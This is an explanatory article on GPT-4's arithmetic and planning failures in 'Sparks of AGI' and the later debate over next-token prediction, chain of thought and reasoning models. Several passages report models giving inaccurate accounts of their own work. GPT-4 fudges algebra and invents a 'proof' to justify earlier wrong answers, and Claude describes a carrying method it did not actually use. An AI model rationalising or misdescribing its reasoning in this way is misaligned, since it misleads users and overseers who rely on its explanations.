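# GPT-4's arithmetic and planning failures in the "Sparks of AGI" paper

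## What GPT-4 got wrong and how the authors explained it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI announced it in March 2023. That same month, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen co-authors at Microsoft Research, who had worked with a version still in development, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system with broad abilities, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", at or above human level (quoted in *Paper Review*, a set of university slides by Sharick, 2023). As the technology news site The Decoder reported, they did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect, that it came close to doing everything a person can do,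 or that it had goals of its own.

Section 8 of "Sparks of AGI" presents tasks that look easy but that GPT-4 failed, and attributes the failures to a lack of planning. The authors include planning in their definition of AGI, so this weakness bears directly on their main claim.

### How GPT-4 writes

Language models process and generate text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

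GPT-4 is autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token at a time based on all the tokens before it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) defines this procedure as a loop. In each pass, the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, assigns a probability to each possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. No step changes an earlier token.

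GPT-4 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, a single pass through its layers. It uses one pass to finish "Mary had a little" with "lamb", and one pass to produce a token in the answer to a multiplication problem. The essay *The Limitations of GPT-4* calls this limit on processing steps per token "a hard cap on sequential thought".

The cap applies to each token, though, not to the whole answer. Whatever the model writes becomes input to its later passes, so it can use a written intermediate result when producing later tokens. Intermediate working that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought, and asking GPT-4 to go step by step was often enough to produce one.

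### A sum

The simplest failure is 7\*4 + 8\*8, which equals 92. GPT-4 gave 88 when it answered immediately, according to *Limitations of Generative Pre‑trained Transformers*, a secondhand article on the developers' site Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community. When the model answers without first writing down the products, 28 and 64, it has to compute and add them inside the passes that produce the answer.

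Bubeck and colleagues then had the model write out its intermediate steps. Sharick reproduces their prompt for a harder sum of the same form, 116\*114 + 178\*157. The sum is followed by "Let's think step by step" and a request for all the intermediate steps before the final solution. The steps are two long multiplications (13,224 and 27,946) and one addition (41,170). Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community reports that with this kind of prompt GPT-4 got every sum right when the numbers were between 1 and 40, and 90% of them when the range went up to 200. Its figures for immediate answers contradict one another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. There is little doubt that writing out the steps helped, because it also helped with a question about prime numbers. Asked how many primes lie between 150 and 250, GPT-4 said 13. When prompted to list them first and then count, it reached the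 correct total, 18.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give their own example from the public version of GPT-4. They asked it for the price of a pen, given that a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. When the prompt asked for the reasoning first, GPT-4 correctly answered $0.25. When it asked for the answer first, GPT-4 wrote $1.25 and then produced an explanation. The algebra in that explanation is correct up to the pencil's price of $2.25, but GPT-4 then subtracts $2 from $2.25 and gets $1.25, which matches the answer it had already given.

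### A number puzzle

When Bubeck presented the paper at MIT in March 2023, he used the same sum for a different task, which Cal Newport describes in *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* (New Yorker, March 2024). GPT-4 had to change exactly one number on the left side of 7\*4 + 8\*8 = 92 to make the total 106. It gave a wrong answer. "The arithmetic is shaky," Bubeck told the audience.

There are only four numbers to change, so it is easy to check them all:

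| Number to change | Equation to solve | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | *n* × 4 + 64 = 106 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 7 × *n* + 64 = 106 | 6 |
| first 8 | 28 + *n* × 8 = 106 | 9.75 |
| second 8 | 28 + 8 × *n* = 106 | 9.75 |

Only 7\*6 works with whole numbers. Newport's wording of the puzzle also allows 10.5, but the intended answer is clearly the 6. Bubeck said he used a shortcut. The total has to rise by 14, and adding one to the 4 raises it by 7, so adding two gives the right total. Adding one to the 7 raises the total by 4, and adding one to either 8 raises it by 8, but 14 is not a multiple of 4 or 8. Bubeck called his method "some kind of planning" because he was thinking ahead about what he would need.

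Bubeck used different numbers when he told the story in the first episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). There the left-hand side is 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, and the rule allows a change to one digit, not one number. This makes the search bigger, with 54 possible edits (six digits with nine alternatives each). In this version GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and failed. Then, Bubeck said, "the failure becomes part of its truth", and the model kept making mistakes to justify it. The pen-and-pencil answer went wrong in much the same way. Neither Newport's account nor the podcast gives GPT-4's exact reply, so it is hard to know whether it ever tried the options one by one in writing.

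Section 8 also has a more familiar puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves disks of different sizes between three rods, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. According to Newport, the authors explained the rules and gave GPT-4 a position that can be solved in five moves, and GPT-4 got it wrong. The authors counted the puzzle as a test of looking ahead because here too a move that looks reasonable now can lead to a dead end later.

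### A poem

GPT-4 had to write a short poem whose last line repeated the first line's words in reverse order. It began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and ended with "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

GPT-4 reversed the words correctly in "Crowd the across voice his heard I", so the mistake cannot lie in the reversing. The reversal deserves a little more credit than it seems to, because the result is a very unlikely English sentence. McCoy and colleagues later tested a released version of GPT-4 on reversing sequences of words, and it was right 97% of the time when the correct output was a likely English sentence but only 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

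GPT-4 went wrong in its choice of first line. English puts "the" before its noun and "across" before the phrase it governs, so a line with either word usually becomes ungrammatical when reversed. Opening with "I heard" also causes a problem, because the last line must then end with "heard I". The first line has to be written with its reversal in mind. "Stars watched sailors" works because it becomes "Sailors watched stars", which is grammatical and has a new meaning. Newport wrote a poem on the same pattern in under a minute, beginning with "Darkness requires light" and ending with "Light requires Darkness", and called the result terrible.

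The accounts differ on what the prompt required. Newport says that every line had to make sense in grammar and content. Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community give a shorter prompt that required only the reversed words. The poem counts as a failure only under Newport's version. If the shorter version were the whole prompt, GPT-4 would have followed it exactly, and the complaint would be about taste.

The rest of the poem, which the Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community reprints, is better made than its last line. The poem's seven lines are roughly symmetrical around the middle one. "He sang of love and hope and dreams" comes back two lines later as "In dreams and hope and love he sang", and "A melody that drew me in" comes back as "He drew me in with melody". These echoes are good English because GPT-4 was free to alter a word or two when it reversed lines it had already written. But GPT-4 did not choose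 the opening with the ending in mind.

### One diagnosis for three demands

The sum, the puzzle and the poem are hard in different ways. The sum involves no choices, so anyone who knows the procedure just multiplies twice and adds, and the only difficulty is remembering 28 and 64 in the meantime. The puzzle adds a search, since there are several options, most of which fail, and the solver has to try them before committing to one. Each trial is itself a small sum, so the solver also has to remember some results. The poem requires very little memory or search, but the writer has to look ahead because the right first word depends on a last line that does not exist yet.

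Bubeck and colleagues group these failures under "lack of planning", with one part on arithmetic and reasoning and another on text generation. The label fits the poem well but is a stretch for the sum. A person who gets 7\*4 + 8\*8 wrong without pencil and paper has lost track of a number, which nobody would call a failure to plan.

"Sparks of AGI" argues that GPT-4 makes arithmetic and planning errors because it relies on a "local and greedy process of generating the next word", without a global or deep understanding of the task or the output. A greedy process picks whatever looks best at the current step and ignores the later consequences of that choice. McCoy and colleagues summarise the argument of the paper's Section 8 in similar terms: language models write one word at a time, are not explicitly trained to plan far ahead, and cannot change a word once they have written it.

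This account also predicts that GPT-4 should do well with local constraints, and "Sparks of AGI" gives an example. The authors asked for a story about unicorns with a dark twist, in which the first letters of the sentences spelled out "I am Da Vinci Three". GPT-4 managed both, except that in the version reprinted by Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community, the acrostic stops one letter short, with a single E at the end. An acrostic is a local constraint because each sentence only needs to start with the right letter. The reversed line is a global constraint because it links two distant places in the text, and the first is already fixed when the model reaches the second.

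"Sparks of AGI" then drew a broader distinction, which Sharick describes, between incremental and discontinuous tasks. Incremental tasks, such as summarising an article or solving a maths problem with a standard procedure, can be done gradually, a word or a sentence at a time. Discontinuous tasks, such as writing a joke or proposing a new scientific hypothesis, need a "Eureka" idea that gradual progress won't produce. The authors compared the two to fast and slow thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for quick automatic judgement and slow deliberate reasoning. They thought GPT-4 had only the fast kind. The sum is an incremental task by this definition, and GPT-4 did solve such sums once it could write down the steps.

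"Sparks of AGI" blames GPT-4's architecture fairly firmly, but with hedges. Its introduction calls the lack of planning "likely" a direct consequence of the model's autoregressive design. The paper accepts that writing out the steps fixed much of the arithmetic, but it also holds that working in strict sequence "sometimes poses a more profound difficulty" that telling the model to go step by step would not remove. The evidence for that stronger claim is somewhat thin. Rare Earth Juejin Tech Community report that GPT-4's poem improved when the prompt told it to plan the first sentence beforehand. They do not print the improved poem, so their report is weak evidence, but if it is right, even the clearest case of missing foresight improved with some written preparation.

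Bubeck was less categorical on the podcast. He said that he comes up with a whole plan when he does mathematics, and that GPT-4 could not do this kind of long-term planning. But he was not sure that people do anything very different from next-word prediction when they simply talk. Newport, writing a year after the paper, went much further than its authors and said that neither larger models nor different training could fix the problem.

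The authors left open which of GPT-4's weaknesses a bigger model and more data might fix within next-word prediction, and which would need a change to the architecture. According to Sharick, they suggested letting a model call on outside tools such as a calculator, building in long-term memory, and moving beyond predicting single words. Their most ambitious proposal was a deeper "slow-thinking" mechanism that would oversee the "fast-thinking" mechanism of next-word prediction.

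## The view that next-word prediction prevents planning

"Sparks of AGI" called GPT-4's lack of planning a "likely" consequence of its autoregressive design. Over the following year, some critics made stronger claims. Their best-known arguments concern how a model generates text, but a better one concerns how developers train it.

### One direction, one pass

A person who wants to turn 92 into 106 tries a change, works out the new total, and goes back if it is wrong. In March 2024 Newport argued that a language model cannot do this, because its architecture is "static and feedforward" and cannot loop back or explore new possibilities when a problem requires it. He ruled out bigger models and more training as remedies, because a bigger model has more layers but still passes the input through each of them once, in one direction, and training changes only the numbers inside the layers. He was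 more hopeful about pairing language models with separate programs that can simulate the future.

This is a good argument about a single token. But a reader replied on Newport's website that feeding a model's output back into it creates a loop, and that ChatGPT can write a plan step by step and then follow it. Someone else objected that this would be "terribly inefficient", which may well be true but doesn't show that the model can't plan.

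In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Konstantine Arkoudas (2023) had already tested the model on 21 simple problems, most of them invented so that it could not have memorised the answers. It solved none. Its answer to 1405 × 1421 was off by 480, and it counted 28 negation signs in a row of 27.

Arkoudas also objected to a remedy that Bubeck's team had suggested, letting the model call on outside tools. He argued that deciding how to split up a problem and which tool gets which part is planning, which requires reasoning, so tools can't make up for a model's inability to reason. He added that planning is computationally very hard even in simplified settings, and he called it "naive" to expect general-purpose language models to do it with any success.

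But Arkoudas did not think next-word prediction rules out planning. His point about computational difficulty applies to every algorithm, and he accepted that hard problems often have enough structure to be solvable in practice. He found it implausible that a language model would ever reason as well as an average engineer, but he would not call it impossible, and he limited his conclusion to GPT-4. His paper is evidence about one model in 2023, so it can't establish Newport's claim about all language models.

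### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, offered a more general argument in one line of algebra. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Suppose that each token has a probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that no later token can bring it back. The probability that an answer of L tokens is correct is then

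P(correct) = (1 − ε)^L

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that a 200-token answer is fully correct is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Lowering the error rate only delays the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

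In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun wanted a redesigned system that scores how well a possible answer fits the question, searches for a good answer in an abstract internal form, and only then turns it into text. He expected many systems to be able to plan their answers within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. He also objected that autoregressive models use a fixed amount of computation per token, so the total depends on the length of the answer and not on the difficulty of the question.

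One reply starts from a basic rule of probability. The probability of any text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) × …

A good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts that took a lot of planning. A perfect predictor would almost never open a reversed-line poem with "I heard", because good poems of that kind almost never begin that way. But this only shows that such a predictor exists. Training may not produce it, and a single pass may not have enough computation to run it.

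Another reply disputes the formula's assumptions. Miranda lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the podcast. The assumption about recovery matters even more. Suppose a model still has a 1% chance per token of going off track, but also a 10% chance per token of getting back on track once it is off. After 200 tokens, it has about a 91% chance of being on track, and that chance stays the same however long the text gets. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that models that reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

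GPT-4 was not very good at recovering from errors. Arkoudas asked it for a counterexample to a valid rule of logic. It offered one, admitted when questioned that there might not be any, and then produced a "proof" that one existed. A participant in the LessWrong discussion made GPT-4 analyse the board in writing before each chess move. It played decent, legal chess for 24 moves and then proposed three illegal replies to a check. The discussion also included a more careful version of LeCun's worry: long outputs drift away from the text a model learned from, so it has few examples of how to recover. On this view, models should struggle most with the kinds of writing where people do their thinking in private and publish only the result, such as scientific papers.

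The compounding argument explains very little in Section 8 of "Sparks of AGI", whatever its merits for long texts. GPT-4's wrong answer to the sum was "88", and at an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of one or two tokens should be right at least 98% of the time. The poem went wrong in its opening words, before errors could build up. The argument fits the pattern Bubeck described on the podcast, in which GPT-4 made further mistakes while justifying its first one, but it doesn't explain the first mistake.

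LeCun later put more weight on a different objection, which has little to do with arithmetic or poems. The Decoder reported that, in a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, he accepted that predicting tokens works for language, where there is a finite list of words, but argued that it fails for the continuous physical world.

### Writing and training

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the debate had failed to distinguish writing token by token, where the model builds on its own earlier output, from teacher-forcing, the usual training method. In teacher-forcing, the model predicts each token of a correct answer from the correct earlier tokens. If it guesses the third token wrong, it still receives the correct one before predicting the fourth.

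LeCun's formula concerns errors made while generating text. It assumes a small per-token error rate ε, meaning that training went well and the model nearly always predicts the right next token. Such a model has learned a good plan but sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out, which a program that checks for errors and backtracks could correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan question whether training goes that well. They suspected that it would fail on lookahead tasks, in which the model must work out a later token before it can choose an early one well.

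### The path-star graph

To test this, they designed a simple lookahead task on a path-star graph, which has a start node in the middle and several separate paths leading out from it. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one path, and must write out the path from start to goal.

In a small example, two paths start at 12: 12 → 40 → 7 → 33 and 12 → 85 → 61 → 9. The goal is 9, so the correct answer is 12, 85, 61, 9. This is easy to find by working backward from the goal, because only 61 links to 9, only 85 links to 61, and the start links to 85.

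Teacher-forcing makes most of this answer even easier. When the model has to predict 61, its input already includes 85, so it can find the link that begins with 85 and copy the other end. It can get 9 from 61 the same way. Neither prediction requires the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

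The shortcut doesn't work for 85, because two links leave the start. To predict 85, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, and by this point in training it has very little to learn this from. It could have learned the individual steps of the trace by predicting the later nodes, but the shortcut already predicts those perfectly. The only signal left is whether the whole chain of steps is right or wrong. A model that gets most of the steps right does no better than one that gets none, so training can't improve the trace gradually. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works.

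The experiments bear this out. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, with different labels. These are the results for GPT-2 Large on short paths:

| Paths | Random guess | Normal training | First node only | Path reversed | Earlier nodes hidden |
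|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With *d* paths, normal training gives an accuracy of about 1/*d*, the same as picking a path at random and following it. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal (the graphs with 20 paths were an exception). When they supplied the correct first node, the small transformer usually finished even very long paths without error. The failure therefore came entirely from one token, the first node, rather than from errors compounding along the path.

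Training on the reversed path removes the problem, since every node then follows from the one before it by a simple lookup. For the last column, the researchers replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless symbol, which made the shortcut impossible. On the easier graphs, GPT-2 Large then learned to work out the entire path internally before producing its first node. It failed completely on graphs with 20 paths, and also on longer paths. Still, the architecture could do this kind of lookahead, and normal training had failed to teach it.

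Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test models anywhere near GPT-4's size, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text, so their findings may not apply to GPT-4. In their results for three-digit addition, a small model needed fewer examples when it learned to write the answer's digits in reverse, which suggests a milder version of the effect.

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tried a similar path-finding task on larger models, but made it symmetrical so that reversing the path would not help. A small autoregressive model did barely better than chance when the right choice required looking two or more nodes ahead, and scaling it up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not solve the task. But a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, already trained on a large body of text, solved every case after further training.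 So did a small model that learned to fill in missing tokens in any order. Next-token training does not make lookahead impossible, but it looks like an inefficient way to learn it, and small models sometimes seem unable to learn it this way.

### The poem as an analogy

The reversed-line poem has much the same structure as the path-star graph. The first line is hard to choose because nothing earlier in the text reveals it, while the last line only needs to be copied. GPT-4 copied correctly but chose the wrong first line, just as the path-star models followed their paths correctly but chose the wrong ones.

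This is only an analogy. Nobody trained GPT-4 on 200,000 such poems, so it may have lacked practice, and many first lines would have worked, whereas the graph allows only one first node. The remedy would also differ, because the writer needs to try a line, reverse it and check the result before committing to it. Writing the poem from the end would not help, since whichever line comes first has to make sense in both directions.

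Bachmann and Nagarajan extend their argument to stories. If a character's betrayal in chapter two makes sense only because of a secret revealed in chapter four, the writer has to invent the secret before writing the betrayal. They conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained only on finished stories would learn to explain twists after the fact without learning to set them up.

### What each version predicts

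Reasoning models keep the autoregressive design, but developers train them to write a long draft before they answer. This training is largely reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its final answer is right. The arguments above lead to different predictions about these models.

On Newport's account, drafting changes nothing important, because the layers still run in one direction and true planning should stay out of reach. LeCun's formula, taken literally, predicts that drafting makes answers worse. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token draft has about one chance in 23,000 of being free of errors. But his objection about fixed computation suggests that drafting should help, because a longer draft gives the model more computation to spend on a hard question. Arkoudas would want to test the model before drawing a conclusion.

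If Bachmann and Nagarajan are right, letting a model write a draft before answering should improve its results a lot. They note that finding the first node takes a chain of thought, the reversed path, which their models had no chance to write down before answering. In a draft, a model could trace the path back from the goal one easy step at a time. It could also follow a path at random, check whether it reaches the goal, and try another if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning should help too, though this is an inference from their argument that they did not test. During this training the model builds on its own tokens, so it has no correct answer to copy from.

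If the same account is right, models will still have trouble wherever they must answer immediately. Bachmann and Nagarajan also doubt that training on written-out steps will carry over easily to stories, where it is unclear what the steps would be. The reversed-line poem should be easier, because a model can write a candidate line, reverse it, and discard it if the result is nonsense.

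## The view that GPT-4 lacked room to work, tested on arithmetic

On the rival reading of GPT-4's failures, the model answered 88 to 7\*4 + 8\*8 because it had to do the whole calculation inside the passes that produced the answer, not because of next-word prediction. A person who has to answer instantly may well get it wrong too, and nobody would conclude from that mistake that people can't do arithmetic.

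A single pass limits the number of serial steps, meaning steps that have to follow one another, more than the total amount of calculation. GPT-4 is a transformer, a type of network that sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer, so the number of layers caps the number of serial steps.

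If the model answers 7\*4 + 8\*8 in a single pass, the same layers can work out 28 and 64 together, because neither product depends on the other. Later layers then have to add them and turn the total into a token. If the model writes out its working, one pass produces 28, another produces 64, and both numbers are in the input when it reaches the addition. Each pass then has to do at most one operation and can use the full stack of layers for it.

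### What written steps add in theory

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a version of this argument for arithmetic. Take a transformer with any fixed number of layers, and let the layers widen as fast as any polynomial in the length of the expression. Beyond some length, it still can't evaluate every expression without written steps. But a transformer with just five layers can handle expressions of any length if it rewrites the expression after each operation:

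7\*4 + 8\*8 → 28 + 8\*8 → 28 + 64 → 92

The first half of the proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth are strictly weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the length of the input, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Feng and colleagues also simplified the arithmetic by using remainders after division by a prime, so that each number fits in one token.

How much writing does a model need? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared it with the running time of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For an input of length *n*, they proved that

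TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*))

A transformer that writes *t* intermediate tokens can solve anything a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps. The model gains very little if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can keep track of a state that changes with every symbol it reads, which a transformer answering immediately probably can't do for long inputs. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The construction uses a slightly modified architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

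In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result and trained models to test it. One of their four tasks, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, splits easily into parallel parts, but the other three probably don't. In iterated squaring, for example, the model squares a number, keeps the remainder, squares that, and so on. Shallow models solved the serial tasks when they wrote out the steps, while models that didn't write them out needed many layers or failed altogether.

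These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, not whether training finds those parameters. They also concern inputs that keep getting longer, whereas the sum that GPT-4 got wrong has only two operations in sequence, so it is hard to believe that GPT-4 had too few layers for it. The theory shows that a transformer can compute only so much in one pass and that writing out steps raises this limit, but explaining GPT-4's answer of 88 requires evidence about what models learn to do in one pass.

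### Addition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", components that tend to respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

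Researchers who traced how Claude added 36 and 59 found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Claude answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the calculation the researchers had traced.

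The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected contexts, such as when Claude had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that Claude was using the feature to add.

The expression (4 + 5) \* 3 is closer to GPT-4's sum because it has two operations in sequence. Claude correctly completed it with 27, without writing the intermediate 9. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the answer by default, but when the context shows that a multiplication is still to come, they also feed 9 into the next step. The researchers were tracing the pass that produced the answer, so no calculator could have been involved.

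So a model can hold an intermediate result and use it within one pass, at least if it is a model released about a year and a half after GPT-4. GPT-4's answer of 88 looks like a decent estimate combined with a wrong last digit, though a single wrong answer can't establish that. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes, so their examples show that a model can calculate this way but don't show how often it does.

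### Where one pass breaks down

Multiplying larger numbers is much harder. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models with public parameters. The prompt contained only the two numbers and an equals sign, and the models had at most ten tokens for the answer, so they had no tools and no room to work through the problem. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit problems right but under 1% of the three-digit by four-digit ones.

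When Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, gave a wrong answer, it was off by an average of 1.1%. When the tens digit was wrong, it was still odd or even like the correct digit 93% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Models from other families did not show this odd-even pattern, so it may be a quirk of Qwen. But an answer of about the right size with some wrong digits is consistent with the model making a rough estimate and failing to make it exact.

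This is probably not a limit of the architecture, since circuits of fixed depth can multiply two numbers of any length. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give a good reason to blame training instead. They trained tiny two-layer transformers from scratch, without tools, to multiply one four-digit number by another.

A two-layer model trained in the ordinary way, on problems and answers alone, got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. A twelve-layer model did no better. Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer model on the same problems with the intermediate steps written out, and removed eight tokens of those steps at each stage of training. By the end, the training examples contained only the problem and the answer, and the model got every test problem right.

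The researchers' own example, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, helps to show why the ordinary model failed. Long multiplication can go column by column from the right. Each column adds up the products of certain pairs of digits, plus whatever the previous column carried over:

| Column from the right | Products in this column | Carried in | Total | Digit | With ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
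| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | learned early |
| 2 | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | learned early |
| 3 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | learned later |
| 4 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | never learned |
| 5 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | never learned |
| 6 | 3×5 + 8×0 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | never learned |
| 7 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | never learned |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | learned early |

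The rightmost digit of the answer requires only one product of two digits, while the fourth from the right requires four such products and a carry that depends on six earlier ones. The leftmost digit is easier than its position suggests, presumably because a rough estimate of the answer is usually enough to find it. With ordinary training, a model quickly learns the digits at the two ends and then stops improving. All the remaining error is in the middle digits, but small adjustments don't lead the model to combine so many distant pairs of digits.

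The successful model multiplies pairs of digits in its first layer and stores the products at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer. The model learned this procedure from written working and could later carry it out without writing the steps down.

To check this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer model without any written working, but also made it predict the running total for each column (the "Total" in the table). It reached 99% accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough, and the ordinary model had lacked a training signal for the intermediate results. The path-star experiments also suggested that the architecture could do the task but that normal training didn't teach it.

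Model size may help more than the twelve-layer result suggests. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on multiplication after ordinary fine-tuning. The way numbers are encoded also matters. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, point out that most models split a long number into several tokens. When they encoded each number as a single token made of its binary digits, small models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Some failures that seem to come from too few serial steps may therefore come from poor number encoding.

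### Reasoning models

GPT-4 could already write out its working when a prompt asked for it, but reasoning models are trained much more extensively to do this. The best-known early example is o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024 and described in its system card as "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought" (OpenAI, 2024). The training uses many problems with checkable answers and makes chains of thought that reach the right answer more likely.

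Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explains how reinforcement learning differs from imitating written solutions. Suppose the example in the training text is "2+2=4". A model that learns by imitation loses credit for writing "Two and two make four", just as it does for "2+2=5", because neither matches the example. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. But a model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward, so developers start with one that has already learned to predict text.

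*o1 a technical primer*, an article on the Alignment Forum, places o1's innovation mainly in the data and training process rather than the architecture. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning led o1 to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors.

Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI by then, was also struck that nobody had given the model any tactics. He said it had learned everything through reinforcement learning, which he called "insane". In 2023 he had described GPT-4 making further mistakes to justify its first one. In 2026 he argued on OpenAI's podcast that a model must find and fix its own errors to produce long proofs, because one mistake invalidates the whole proof. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he also said that OpenAI's training methods are not specific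 to mathematics.

### Multiplication with working allowed

The early evidence on o1's arithmetic is informal. A reader of Understanding AI asked models to multiply by the school method and show every step, including the carries. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, could multiply two-digit numbers and sometimes three-digit ones. o1 could usually handle five digits but not six. The number of digit products grows with the square of the length, so five-digit multiplication requires 25 products, compared with 4 for two digits and 9 for three. Both models had room to write out their steps, which suggests that o1's training had made it better at using that room.

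The article's author ran another informal test, using stories in which people move marbles between jars. GPT-4o could keep count for about 50 steps but lost count at 70. The o1 models managed up to 200 steps and made many mistakes at 250. All of them used the same simple method, updating the totals line by line. Neither the reader nor the author said whether tools were off.

Kreitner and colleagues ran a much larger test on eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, using numbers of up to 15 significant digits and telling the models not to use calculators. Nearly all the models sorted and compared numbers perfectly, and they did very well at addition with or without much reasoning. Their results differed on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations. No model without a long chain of thought scored above 60% on these tasks, where the score roughly measures how many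 leading digits are right before the first error. Scores rose only when the models could write a lot, typically 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one calculation.

The lack-of-room view predicts this. Models can do addition, which mostly needs short carries, almost immediately, but they do multiplication badly until they can write down its many intermediate results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, so these scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

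The results are also hard to reconcile with the argument that errors compound, so that longer answers are bound to drift away from the truth. A model that gets at least half of its 5,000-token calculations right must either make a fatal error less than once in about 7,000 tokens or be able to recover from its errors.

### Calculators, cost and habit

Companies can connect their models to calculators or program code without showing it. Kreitner and colleagues say they can't rule this out, so they treat the scores of closed models as an upper limit. They have some reason to doubt that calculators explain the results, because the visible reasoning looked like working by hand and the models often got the answer wrong. More importantly, the case for written working doesn't depend on closed models. Li and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues all trained their own transformers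 without calculators and found that success depended on written steps.

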